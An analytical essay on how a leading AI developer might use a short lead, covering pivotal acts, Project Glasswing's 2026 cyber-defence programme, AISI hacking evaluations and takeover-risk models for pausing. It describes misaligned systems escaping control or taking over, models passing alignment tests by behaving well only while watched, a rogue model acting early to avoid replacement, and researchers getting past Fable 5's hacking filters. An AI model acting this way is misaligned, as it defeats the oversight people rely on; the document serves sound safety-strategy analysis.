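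Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Fitting today's AI into a business takes a lot of tedious work. A later system might join a company like a remote employee, read its documents, learn its software and start work. Aschenbrenner expected companies to find such a system much easier to adopt than its weaker predecessors. He thought they might skip the intermediate products, in which case adoption would jump suddenly.

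These positions are largely compatible because they concern different causes of delay. An AI system that can do a skilled engineer's job can connect itself to old databases, write the missing code and train the staff. But someone at the power company must give it permission to control a power station, and will want to know who pays if something goes wrong.

Adoption also depends on reliability. Margondai and colleagues report a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that the tasks AI can complete 80% of the time are only about a quarter as long as those it can complete half the time. A company may accept occasional failures in a report that an employee checks, but a utility will want much higher reliability before it lets AI rewrite its control software. If AI reaches that standard late in the takeoff period, self-installing AI may appear when little of the window remains.

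Emergencies can speed up human decisions. More than half of the world's people had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine by the end of 2021, a year after the first large vaccination campaigns began. Governments paid for the vaccines, regulators gave them priority, and people could see the disease around them. A leader with an aligned system might get the same cooperation after a frightening AI incident. Before such an incident, the leader would be asking institutions such as hospitals to adopt the system quickly because of a danger that many experts still dispute.

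Six months is therefore probably long enough for aligned systems to reach the large software suppliers and some well-run companies, especially those that are already customers, but probably too short to reach most hospitals, utilities and government offices. Slow adoption also restrains misaligned systems that depend on ordinary sales to gain influence, but not one that a criminal group runs on its own chips.

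### Would ordinary uses stop the next dangerous project?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects relying on ordinary adoption. He argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that useful, modest applications of AI will not stop another developer from building a system that destroys the world six months or a year later. In his view, the first developer to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, must perform a "pivotal act", one action large enough to prevent every other AGI project. His example was burning all GPUs, the chips that run AI.

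He added that no weak pivotal act exists. A system too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop all other projects, since people would otherwise have found a way to do so already. A system strong enough to stop them is dangerous if misaligned. The careful developer would then have to align a very powerful system within its lead-time window, before the system could do anything that mattered. Selling security software would help only at the margin, even if many hospitals bought it.

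The argument assumes that one misaligned system could cause a catastrophe even when aligned ones are common, and that governments will not stop dangerous projects themselves. If aligned systems can contain a misaligned one, nobody needs to prevent every dangerous project.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, accepted that no weak act would be enough but objected to having one company plan a strong one. He argued that humanity may need to change course, but that many institutions can each carry out part of the change. His example was an "AI immune system" made up of a much more secure internet and a network of devices that could use electromagnetic pulses to disable computers running rogue AI. Critch would call this a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies designed, built and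 installed the parts under their own authority.

Critch thought the process would be safer because it could happen piece by piece. He also argued, in his earlier post *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, that intending to perform a pivotal act does harm long before anyone performs it. If a company plans to destroy its competitors' chips, those competitors have good reason to fear it and to race to act first. The company would also need staff willing to break into other companies and violate national borders, and its own chief executive might worry about what those staff would do next.

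Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the immune system only sounded gentler because Critch had left out the details. Whoever ran it would have to monitor every computer in the world, he wrote, and he asked what violence they would use against countries that refused. He said he had chosen to talk about burning GPUs to be frank that such measures are frightening. Another commenter pointed out that a false alarm might mean firing a missile into another country.

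Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about this example, since a worldwide network of pulse weapons needs about as much force as the act it is meant to replace. Critch's wider point still holds, because states already control the export of advanced chips and can license data centres within their own borders without a secret plan by one company. But a shared process is slow, because several governments must each pass laws and build agencies. If that takes five years, a six-month window covers a tenth of it. Critch claimed only that a process is safer and more practical to attempt, and did not predict success.

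Karnofsky's position lies between the two. He thought things could go well without any identifiable pivotal act, and he wanted to begin with sales, standards and monitoring. If those could not contain dangerous systems, he would have an international agency recommend that governments suppress AI development or deployment, using cyberattacks or a credible threat of military force if necessary. Adoption of aligned AI could reduce the need for this last resort, but could also make it more feasible because governments with aligned AI would be better at finding secret projects.

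Aligned systems could also be dangerous if they spread widely. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers a world in which many people control AI that faithfully obeys them. If such systems can rapidly improve themselves and the side that attacks first probably wins, every owner has a reason to strike early. The post's preferred solution is for governments to declare a worldwide moratorium on further development, enforce it with their own AI and share the benefits. This risk is lower when many people use products that a careful company runs on its own servers and can withdraw than when many people have the weights.

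### When would a majority of aligned systems be enough?

Karnofsky hopes that aligned systems will outnumber misaligned ones, but this helps only if numbers decide the outcome. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gives a reason to think they do. Suppose a misaligned AI has a plan for gaining influence over the long-run future. The assumption is that a group of humans with similar resources, helped by aligned AI, could follow an equivalent plan and gain about as much influence. For example, if the AI would invest in factories or build better chips, the humans could do the same. If this assumption holds, people who start with 95% of the world's resources could expect to keep about 95% of the influence, even if misaligned systems hold the rest of the resources.

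Christiano offered this as a working assumption and acknowledged ways it could be false. People may care less about the distant future than a misaligned AI does, and spend resources that it would save. They may also hand their resources to a misaligned system because doing so seems sensible at the time. Even if researchers know how to align AI, some people may not bother to use the method.

The cryptographer Wei Dai raised a further difficulty with Christiano in the comments. An aligned system that defers to its user may defer to the user's mistakes. If the winning strategy is too subtle for the user to understand, a misaligned AI can carry it out immediately, while an aligned one may have to explain it first. Christiano answered that the aligned AI should follow what its user would want on reflection, which includes gathering useful resources and keeping the user in control of them. Dai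 doubted that one system could be both so obedient and so competitive. He also suggested treating the assumption as a goal to work towards, which suits a leader planning how to use its window. The leader can ask which advantages a misaligned system would have over the leader's customers, and try to remove those advantages.

The assumption fits competition for money or computing power better than it fits violence. Humans need clean air, food and working hospitals, but a misaligned AI may not. It could therefore release a virus, a strategy that would be useless to humans, and their larger share of the world's factories would not by itself protect them.

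How well a majority of aligned systems can protect against misaligned ones depends on how hard defence is compared with attack. If aligned systems have 95% of the resources and misaligned ones have the rest, the aligned systems can defend everything as long as defence takes less than 19 times the resources that attack does. Patching software might meet this condition, because one fix can protect every copy of a program, but defending billions of people against new viruses might not. Karnofsky accepted that catastrophe could happen even if aligned systems greatly outnumbered misaligned ones, though he did not think this was the right default guess.

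The law may also favor rogue systems, because defenders usually have to respect property, privacy and national borders while looking for them, and rogue systems don't. But the first rogue systems may be weak. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* quotes Ord's observation that a model which expects its developer to replace it within months may have to act at the first opportunity, even if it has little chance of success. Defenders could learn from such failures, and the visible danger would push hospitals to adopt aligned systems faster.

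Growth in computing power can make a majority of aligned systems insufficient for safety, even if their share stays the same. In a comment that Karnofsky included in the playbook, Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the precipice*, noted that effective computing power (chips combined with better algorithms) was growing at least fourfold each year. A developer with one sixteenth of the leader's resources would therefore be as dangerous in a year or two as the leader is today. This is not a great problem if only relative strength matters, because the leader will have grown too. But if some fixed level of capability is enough to cause a catastrophe, a sixteenfold advantage gives at most two years of extra time. Shulman thought that time was worth having, mainly because researchers might use it to make alignment work.

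### Giving rivals a cheap alignment method

The leader could also reduce the number of misaligned systems by giving its competitors the means to build aligned ones. Karnofsky described the ideal alignment method as cheap enough for any company to use and effective even on systems far more capable than humans, but he did not think one was imminent.

When there are many developers, a small reduction in the safety tax can make it much more likely that all of them make the extra effort safety requires. With ten independent developers, raising each one's chance of doing so from 90% to 99% would raise the chance that all ten do from about 35% to 90%. A method can also spread much faster than a product, because it needs to be adopted by ten research teams rather than thousands of hospitals, and each team has its own reason to want AI that follows instructions.

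A large safety tax works against the adoption plan, because the careful developer's products would be slower or more expensive and ordinary buyers would tend to choose the careless rival's. The leader could sell at a loss for a while, but it would then be losing money on sales that Karnofsky expected to bring money in. Wide adoption is most promising when the safety tax is small and defence is easier than attack. If the tax is large and a single attacker can do enormous damage, the leader would do better to use its lead time to get governments to stop dangerous projects.

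Even a cheap alignment method can do harm if it lowers the risk enough for a company to release a system but not enough for the world to benefit. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) calls this the dangerous valley problem. Suppose a company would earn $10 billion by releasing a system and could lose at most $50 billion, its entire value, in a disaster that would cost the world $10 trillion. If the chance of disaster is 30%, the company expects to lose $15 billion and holds the system back. A better alignment method lowers the chance to 5%. The company now expects to lose only $2.5 billion, so it releases the system, and the world faces an expected loss of $500 billion. If the company's earnings were the only benefit, the world would gain from the release only if the chance of disaster were below 0.1%.

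But if the company would have gone ahead anyway, the method cuts the world's expected loss from $3 trillion to $500 billion. So the leader has a strong case for sharing an imperfect method with a reckless competitor, and a weaker one for sharing it with a competitor held back only by doubts about safety. The leader may find it hard to tell which kind of competitor it is dealing with, because both will say they take safety seriously.

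Karnofsky's imagined international agency might help by requiring every powerful system to do as well on alignment tests as it would if its developer had used the best known technique. The leader would publish improvements, and the agency would raise the standard to match. This would require tests that a misaligned system cannot pass by behaving well only while observed, and the agency would need access to every serious project.

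An alignment method that works perfectly raises what *Safeguarding the Safeguards* calls the bad principal problem, where the principal is whoever the AI obeys. A dictator who fears that his AI may turn on him has a reason to limit its power, and a reliable alignment method would remove that reason. Karnofsky wanted developers to share dangerous information only with those they judged cautious, but careless competitors are the ones who most need an alignment method. Methods for making AI safe also overlap with methods for making it useful. Training on human feedback, which researchers developed partly to make AI follow people's intentions, also helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use.

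## What happened in 2026 when defenders got a dangerous capability first?

An adaptation buffer is the time between when a dangerous capability first appears in the most advanced AI models and when it becomes widely available. Helen Toner used the term in 2025, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, for the period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still prepare. The buffer may last longer than the lead-time window, because the window closes when one careless developer catches up, while the buffer lasts until ordinary criminals can get the capability.

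Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that a buffer is always temporary, because a given level of capability quickly becomes cheaper to reproduce. A task that once needed one of the world's best computing clusters can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop a couple of years later. A government that wanted to keep the capability from criminals indefinitely would have to watch more and more people. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argued that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Toner thought developers could lengthen the buffer by delaying a capability's spread for a while, and researchers could lengthen it by forecasting the capability earlier so that defenders start sooner.

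### A head start for about 50 organisations

Anthropic tried the first approach on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company kept the model off general sale and gave about 50 organisations access through a defensive programme, Project Glasswing. Its *Project Glasswing* page lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners, and says Anthropic will provide up to $100 million in free use.

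The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on the simulated company network that Kimi K3 later faced. AISI estimated that the full attack would take human experts 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed it. But AISI had given the model access to the network and told it to attack, no security team was watching, and the test didn't penalize actions that would normally set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks.

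Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range three to thirteen months). Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model turns a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In curl, a heavily audited code library, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Glasswing also greatly increased spending, so the partners may have found more flaws partly because they were looking harder.

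Attackers need to find flaws and exploit them, but defenders can do a great deal by finding and fixing them. If older models were already good at finding flaws, defenders could have started much of this work before April, without special access.

### How long did the buffer last?

On some tests, another American developer caught up within weeks. AISI reported on 30 April that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the same simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts. On AISI's hardest short hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Epoch later explained that some comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. On newer, harder tests, the version that Glasswing partners used was well ahead of GPT-5.5.

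OpenAI roughly matched Mythos Preview on one of these harder tests in the summer. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, measures whether a model can complete an attack with many stages. Mythos Preview scored 29% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* then reported 59% for the model OpenAI released in September. Mythos Preview's lead over its nearest rival therefore lasted between three weeks and five months, depending on the test.

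The public got a comparable model on 9 June, nine weeks after the restricted release. Anthropic sold it to everyone as Claude Fable 5, and sold the same underlying model to vetted partners as Mythos 5, with fewer restrictions on hacking. Fable 5 has filters that pass requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that over 1,000 hours of outside testing had found no general way around the filters, although AISI had made progress towards one in a short trial.

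As long as the filters worked, criminals could use Fable 5 but not its dangerous capabilities. But a request to find flaws in one's own software looks much like a request to find them in someone else's, and Anthropic chose to block many such ambiguous requests. A hospital's security team could use Fable 5 to write a report, but when it asked for help finding flaws in its own programs, Opus 4.8 would often answer instead.

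Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify some software flaws despite its filters. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that several weaker models could find the same flaws. The company trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Some American organisations had regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, but partners abroad were still waiting at the end of the month. They could still use other Anthropic models, which the order did not cover, but defenders who rely on one company's model can lose access to it if that company's government restricts it.

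The longest part of the buffer is the time until anyone can download a comparable model and remove its safeguards. In July, the best open-weight model that the US government had tested, GLM-5.2, was still far behind Mythos Preview at building software attacks. If the recent lag of four to seven months holds, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November. But AISI warned that the earlier lag did not predict how soon open-weight models would reproduce a jump this large. Anthropic wrote in June that many other companies would have similar models within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards. That forecast would make the buffer eight to fourteen months long, counted from April.

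### Finding flaws was faster than fixing them

In about the first month, Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, adds that several partners were finding flaws over ten times faster than before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself and reported flaws to the maintainers. The table shows the running totals published by Anthropic (2026) for flaws of every severity. The May totals come from Coopersmith's (2026) record of them in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

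| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a released fix | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Almost seven months after the restricted release, maintainers had fixed about 12% of the reported flaws. Between the two dates, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and maintainers released about three fixes a day. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if no new reports arrived.

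The 12% looks worse than it is because many of the November reports were recent. A fairer check counts only the 1,596 flaws that maintainers already knew about in May. Even if all 629 fixes were for these flaws, maintainers had fixed at most 39% of them more than five months later.

These counts could be too high or too low. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic may have missed some fixes. Anthropic also sent more than half of the reports without an independent check, and some of those flaws may not be real. VulnCheck, a security company, noticed that some fixes appeared to predate Anthropic's reports, so the 629 fixes can't all be credited to Glasswing. These errors are unlikely to account for the whole gap of more than 4,000.

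In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, which seems hard to reconcile with such a large backlog. The average probably covers only finished patches, so a flaw that has gone three months without one would not count towards it.

The main shortage was of people to review and fix flaws. By November, the outside security firms that check Anthropic's findings had reviewed about one in six of its 37,966 candidate flaws. Several maintainers said they were badly overstretched, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. By contrast, companies using an ordinary public model, Opus 4.7, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for a volunteer.

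Anthropic's totals do not show how many users installed the fixes. The software industry usually waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details of the flaw, to give users time to update. If Anthropic had reported a flaw on 7 April and the maintainer had taken the average two weeks to patch it, the 45 days would have ended on 5 June, four days before Fable 5 went on sale. If the patch had taken a week longer, they would have ended after the launch. Without the filters, nine weeks would have been long enough for only the quickest repairs.

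The programme also had few partners in power, water, health care and communications, which attackers might target, until Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries on 2 June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the best security tools, while the programme had reached about 200 organisations. Choosing large software suppliers was sensible, but a repair at Microsoft does not fix a hospital's badly configured network or the unmaintained programs it runs.

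Glasswing was therefore a fairly good use of a short lead for companies that control their own code and can update their customers' software automatically, but it did much less for everyone else. Nobody can say how many attacks it prevented, because GPT-5.5 had similar scores on some tests and no cyber catastrophe followed its general release.

### The frontier did not wait

The models improved while maintainers worked through flaws that models had found in the spring. AISI's network tests show how quickly the models improved. The first three rows of the table describe the small network from April, and the last three describe Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network so far.

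| Model | Results published | Network | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | April | Small, weakly defended | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | Small, weakly defended | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | Small, weakly defended | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | December | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | December | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

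AISI designed the Zero Energy network to resemble a well-secured company's. Its security design had passed a review, and no one had deliberately planted a way in, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026). A technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest successful attack took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power.

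AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly warned that the result does not mean a user of the public version could break into a real company. In April AISI had said it wanted to test models against active monitoring and real-time responses, but Zero Energy did not show how they would perform against either.

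Even so, the step from the first network to the second was large and took less than eight months. In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its coming Astra model had reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability, which includes carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI released the model in September. The announcement was the early forecasting that Toner wanted, but it gave defenders only weeks of warning, while many repairs were taking months.

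### Why misaligned systems are harder to prepare for

Toner did not extend the argument to AI systems that escape human control. People have long adapted to tools that criminals misuse, but they have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves. She was also pessimistic about misuse if several new threats arrived within a few years.

Some of the defensive work from 2026 would also help against a misaligned AI system. Once a hospital has fixed a flaw, neither a criminal nor a misaligned system can use it. But an adaptation buffer exists because defenders have a better model than attackers do. A misaligned system might be the most advanced in the world, perhaps inside the leading company, and then there would be no buffer. A misaligned system at a rival that was behind could still improve. A company that had fixed every flaw Mythos Preview could find in April might still have flaws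 that GPT-6.2 Astra could find in December.

Software is also unusually easy to repair, because one fix works for every copy of a program. A misaligned system could win a government official's confidence, or do useful work for years until people relied on it, and no update would remove that trust from everyone at once. The safeguards on Fable 5 would be a poor substitute for a fix, because they were built around dangerous requests from users, and a misaligned system may cause harm while carrying out a harmless request. Anthropic could also withdraw Fable 5 within hours because the model ran on computers that it or its partners controlled, but it would have no such control over a system that a careless rival refused to switch off.

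Glasswing also depended on trusting the model used for defence. Partners let Mythos Preview read the code of some of the world's most important software, and many used it to write the repairs. In its own tests, Anthropic found little misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. If those tests had missed something, the programme would have let a misaligned system help rewrite the software that the programme was supposed to protect.

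## How does the length of the window change the risk of catastrophe?

Forecasters who have estimated the effect of a longer window expect a few extra months to reduce the risk of an AI takeover noticeably, and several extra years to remove most of it. In a takeover, misaligned systems gain control of the world and humans cannot regain it. The estimates are personal judgements, because there are no past takeovers to base them on. The reasoning behind them is more useful than the figures, because it helps readers work out when extra time reduces the risk.

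### Estimates for different amounts of time

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, matched strategies to the amount of time political will could provide. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation allows about ten years of safety work and a slow takeoff. Under Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. Under Plan C, a leading company is willing to use its lead of two to nine months for safety work. Under Plan D, the company is unwilling to do this, and a small team inside it does what it can with limited computing power and almost no extra time. Under Plan E, hardly anyone works on the problem.

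Greenblatt estimated the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. In July 2026 he and five co-authors published AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which uses similar plans with the same letters. Hamamoto (2026) reports in *What Is AI 2040?* that Greenblatt put the risk at about 20% under the new Plan C and 45% under the new Plan D. By his estimates, a willing company with a few months to spare (Plan C) faces less than half the risk of an unwilling one with a small safety team (Plan D).

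The plans differ in what people have time to do. With ten years, researchers can study one generation of AI thoroughly before anyone builds the next. Greenblatt expected that a company with a few months would quickly hand its work over to AI systems, by methods that might be "janky". All a small team can do is get as much safety research as possible out of the company's AI and prepare for a handover that might plausibly be safe. After considering how likely and how dangerous each situation was, Greenblatt still thought most effort should go into improving Plans C and D. The staff and leaders of AI companies therefore matter a great deal in his analysis.

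Eli Lifland, another co-author, compared the plans in more detail. The table shows his central estimates, as Hamamoto reports them, for plans that begin in early 2029. Takeoff here means the period between AI that automates programming and AI capable of taking over.

| Plan | Length of takeoff | Risk of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| D: race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 75% |
| C: the leading company slows down by at least a month | 1.1 years | 60% |
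| C+: US regulation slows development by at least two months | 1.5 years | 55% |
| B: the US sabotages China's AI programme to gain time | 2 to 3 years | 50% |
| A: verified international slowdown | 6 years | 28% |

Lifland had little confidence in the exact figures, but he was confident that a verified slowdown would be much safer than Plans B to D.

Time alone cannot explain these differences. Plan C lasts only about five weeks longer than the race, yet Lifland thought it 15 percentage points safer. Regulation adds almost five more months but lowers the risk by only another five points. A company willing to stop for a month probably also takes more care in other ways, while a racing company may spend as little as 1% of its resources on safety, so a developer that only delayed by five weeks should not expect a 15-point improvement. Similarly, the international slowdown makes takeoff six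 times longer, but Lifland expected it to increase total safety research from 200 person-years to a million.

The co-authors disagreed more about how dangerous AI is than about how much a willing company could help. For Plan D, the lowest estimate of takeover risk was Greenblatt's, at 45%, and the highest was 90%, from Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project's executive director. For Plan C, the lowest was Greenblatt's 20% and the highest was about 70%, from Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen. Greenblatt therefore thought Plan C would lower the risk by 25 points and Kokotajlo by about 20, although their Plan D estimates were 45 points apart.

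The AI Futures Project gave another example in August 2026, in its proposals for slowing down American companies. In the example, takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of takeover. The project thought the government could reduce the total risk to around 40%, while the United States stayed ahead of China, by capping the risk each company may run and bringing in outside assessors with the same access as the company's employees. It separately estimated that domestic rules could gain at most a year or so before China caught up.

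The 40% figure is more optimistic than Lifland's 55% for regulation in the table, probably because Lifland's figure covers both good and bad versions of regulation, while the example describes a well-run system. The project also gave its numbers only for illustration and reported great uncertainty about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

### A model of danger that builds up over time

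Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, turned this example into a model that tracks the danger month by month. The model uses a hazard, which is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Hazards add up. A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12, and

chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−cumulative hazard),

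which is about 11% in this case. It is slightly less than 12% because a world that has its catastrophe in March cannot have its first one in June.

At any moment, the hazard in Gan's model is

hazard = (danger of having the capability + danger of advancing it) × e^(−*S*).

The danger of having a capability builds up every month that the system is in use, even if nobody improves it. For example, a model might escape its developer's control while doing ordinary work. The danger of advancing comes from training a stronger model whose behaviour nobody knows yet. This danger grows with the speed of progress and stops during a pause. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers by the same proportion. Knowledge lasts, so what researchers learn this year also makes next year's stronger systems safer.

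In Gan's main scenario, a developer that spends 5% of its computing power on safety adds 0.086 to *S* each month. If the developer pauses for a year at the start of the takeoff period and then continues at full speed, *S* grows by 1.03 during the pause. Since e^(−1.03) is about 0.36, all later danger is 36% of what it would have been.

1. Without the pause, the risk is 75%. This is a cumulative hazard of 1.39, because 1 − e^(−1.39) = 0.75.
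2. The year of safety work multiplies this by 0.36, which leaves about 0.49, or a 39% risk.
3. The developer still has its existing system during the pause. At that early stage this adds about 0.02, which brings the total to 0.51 and the risk to 40%.

Gan chose the value of 0.086 so that a year's pause would reduce the risk to 40%, matching the AI Futures Project's figure. The model therefore illustrates the project's judgement but gives no independent reason to believe it. It can still help someone who accepts that judgement work out what else to expect.

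In the model, a two-year pause would reduce the risk to 18% and a three-year pause to 8%. Lifland's estimates fall much more slowly, and he still put the risk at 28% with a six-year takeoff. The model's estimates fall faster because it treats the third year of safety work as just as productive as the first. If researchers solve the easier problems first, or if some problems appear only in stronger systems, the later years will help less than the model implies.

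The risk also depends on how the developer uses the time. Gan assumes that using four times as much computing power for safety makes learning 1.5 times as fast. If the developer raised the share of computing power used for safety from 5% to 20% during the year's pause, the risk would fall to about 27% instead of 40%. At 5%, the pause would have to last about six months longer to lower the risk as much.

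The benefit also depends on how dangerous AI is to begin with. Gan tried a version in which racing carries a 25% risk, and the same proportional cut in hazard reduced the risk to 10%, so the year removes 15 percentage points instead of 35. Someone who thinks the danger is small has less reason to give up a year, even if they agree with every other part of the model.

A small slowdown lowers the risk of catastrophe only slightly. In Gan's model, if a developer racing at full speed used slightly less computing power for research and so finished a month later, cumulative hazard would fall by 0.083. That would lower the risk from 75% to about 73%.

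### Should a leader save its lead for later?

In Gan's model, better AI speeds up research, so the developer takes about 15 months to get halfway through takeoff and only three more to finish. Gan assumed that three quarters of the hazard falls in the second half, so the last three months carry a risk of about 65%, compared with 29% for the first 15.

A leader with a few months of lead time should probably save them for late in the takeoff period. The AI Futures Project argues that time is most valuable then, because going too fast is most dangerous at that point and because the AI systems can help with alignment. In the first month of takeoff, a company might have a few hundred safety researchers with AI assistants. A year later it might have the equivalent of many thousands, most of them AI systems.

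A natural place to stop is therefore when AI can do most safety research but is still weak enough for humans to control. Making it more capable would help only if people could still check its work. Once AI systems produce more research than humans can understand, making them smarter adds little that a careful company would use. The company should also save part of its lead for after it hands the research over to AI, since those systems will need time to make their successors safe.

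A leader that waits to pause goes through the first part of takeoff with less safety knowledge, and then pauses while holding a much more dangerous system. With Gan's numbers, each month of having the system adds 0.002 to the cumulative hazard at the start of takeoff and 0.053 at the halfway point, before accounting for any learning during the pause.

The table applies Gan's equation to pauses at these two points. In the last row, AI makes safety research three times as productive during the pause, about as much as Gan assumes it speeds up capability research by then. The calculation assumes computing power stays constant during the pause, as it did when Gan fitted the model.

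| When the leader pauses | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of takeoff | 66% | 57% | 40% |
| Halfway, with no help from AI | 72% | 70% | 67% |
| Halfway, with AI tripling safety learning | 61% | 52% | 45% |

If AI doesn't speed up safety research, the leader should pause at the start. If AI triples the speed of that research, the leader should wait until halfway to take a pause of three or six months, but should still take a full-year pause at the start. However long the halfway pause lasts, the risk cannot fall below about 42%, because the leader has already taken the risks of the first half and must live with a dangerous system while learning.

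The exact percentages deserve little trust, but they show what the disagreement about timing depends on. The case for waiting is good if AI greatly speeds up safety research and the company can keep its AI under tight control during the pause. It is weak if AI is mainly good at capability research, or if a system worth pausing for is too dangerous to keep running.

### Reasons to slow down earlier

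A leader that plans to stop late may miss its stopping point. In Gan's scenario, a company that meant to pause halfway but noticed two months late would already be three quarters of the way through. The AI Futures Project worries that a national slowdown could also come too late. By the time people agree that AI can automate programming, AI may have passed more dangerous milestones, or the government may have changed its mind about slowing down at all. Starting the slowdown earlier would also set a precedent and give officials practice.

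One well-timed pause may also not be enough. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said developers would probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and might have to restart some training with a different design. He thought a few months would probably be too short. Because a misaligned system may hide its failures, developers cannot rely on testing to find problems and then fixing them one by one. Kokotajlo also expected making AI safe to take extra time as well as money.

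Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress and said that AI could take over within six to twelve months. Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. If he is right about the timing, a leader that saves its lead for later may have very little time left to use it.

Rivals are another reason not to leave all the slowing down until the end. Gan simulated American rules while a follower kept racing. A monthly limit on risk and a rule that companies could use only older AI models for research each lowered the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe but raised the chance for the world as a whole. Both slow development mostly in the later part of takeoff, which lets the follower catch up when AI is already very capable. The world then has two dangerous systems, and in the main scenario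 the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate.

Gan contrasted these rules with minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, which spread the delay over the whole takeoff period. The AI Futures Project considers this a drawback because most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak. Both views are reasonable. A regulator who looks only at American companies would prefer to slow them down late, but one who expects China to keep racing has to consider how far along China will be by then.

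According to the AI Futures Project, slowing down before AI can automate programming mostly delays the start of takeoff and does less to lengthen it. A country that slows down this early could also have less of a lead to use later, unless it uses the time to protect its models from theft. The project's members all favour strong measures at about the time AI automates programming. In August they disagreed about starting at once, which some thought clearly good on balance and others thought neutral or only slightly good.

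A leader that is only a few months ahead is probably right to save most of that time for later, provided it has decided in advance what would make it stop and lets outsiders check. A leader that expects a lead of a year or more, perhaps because its government will back it, has less reason to wait.

### When safety work yields little

Delay reduces risk only if people learn something useful in the meantime. If the developer in Gan's model pauses for a year at the start of takeoff and learns nothing, the risk rises from 75% to 76%, because the developer has had its system for an extra year. The same pause halfway through takeoff raises the risk to 87%.

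Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks that humans working with AI on alignment are likely to converge on wrong answers, Mowshowitz reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Soares believes the honest conclusion is probably that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, but that people are more likely to press on than to accept this. Researchers could then spend the extra years becoming more confident without making AI development safer. Soares still sees some value in a long slowdown, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut development down.

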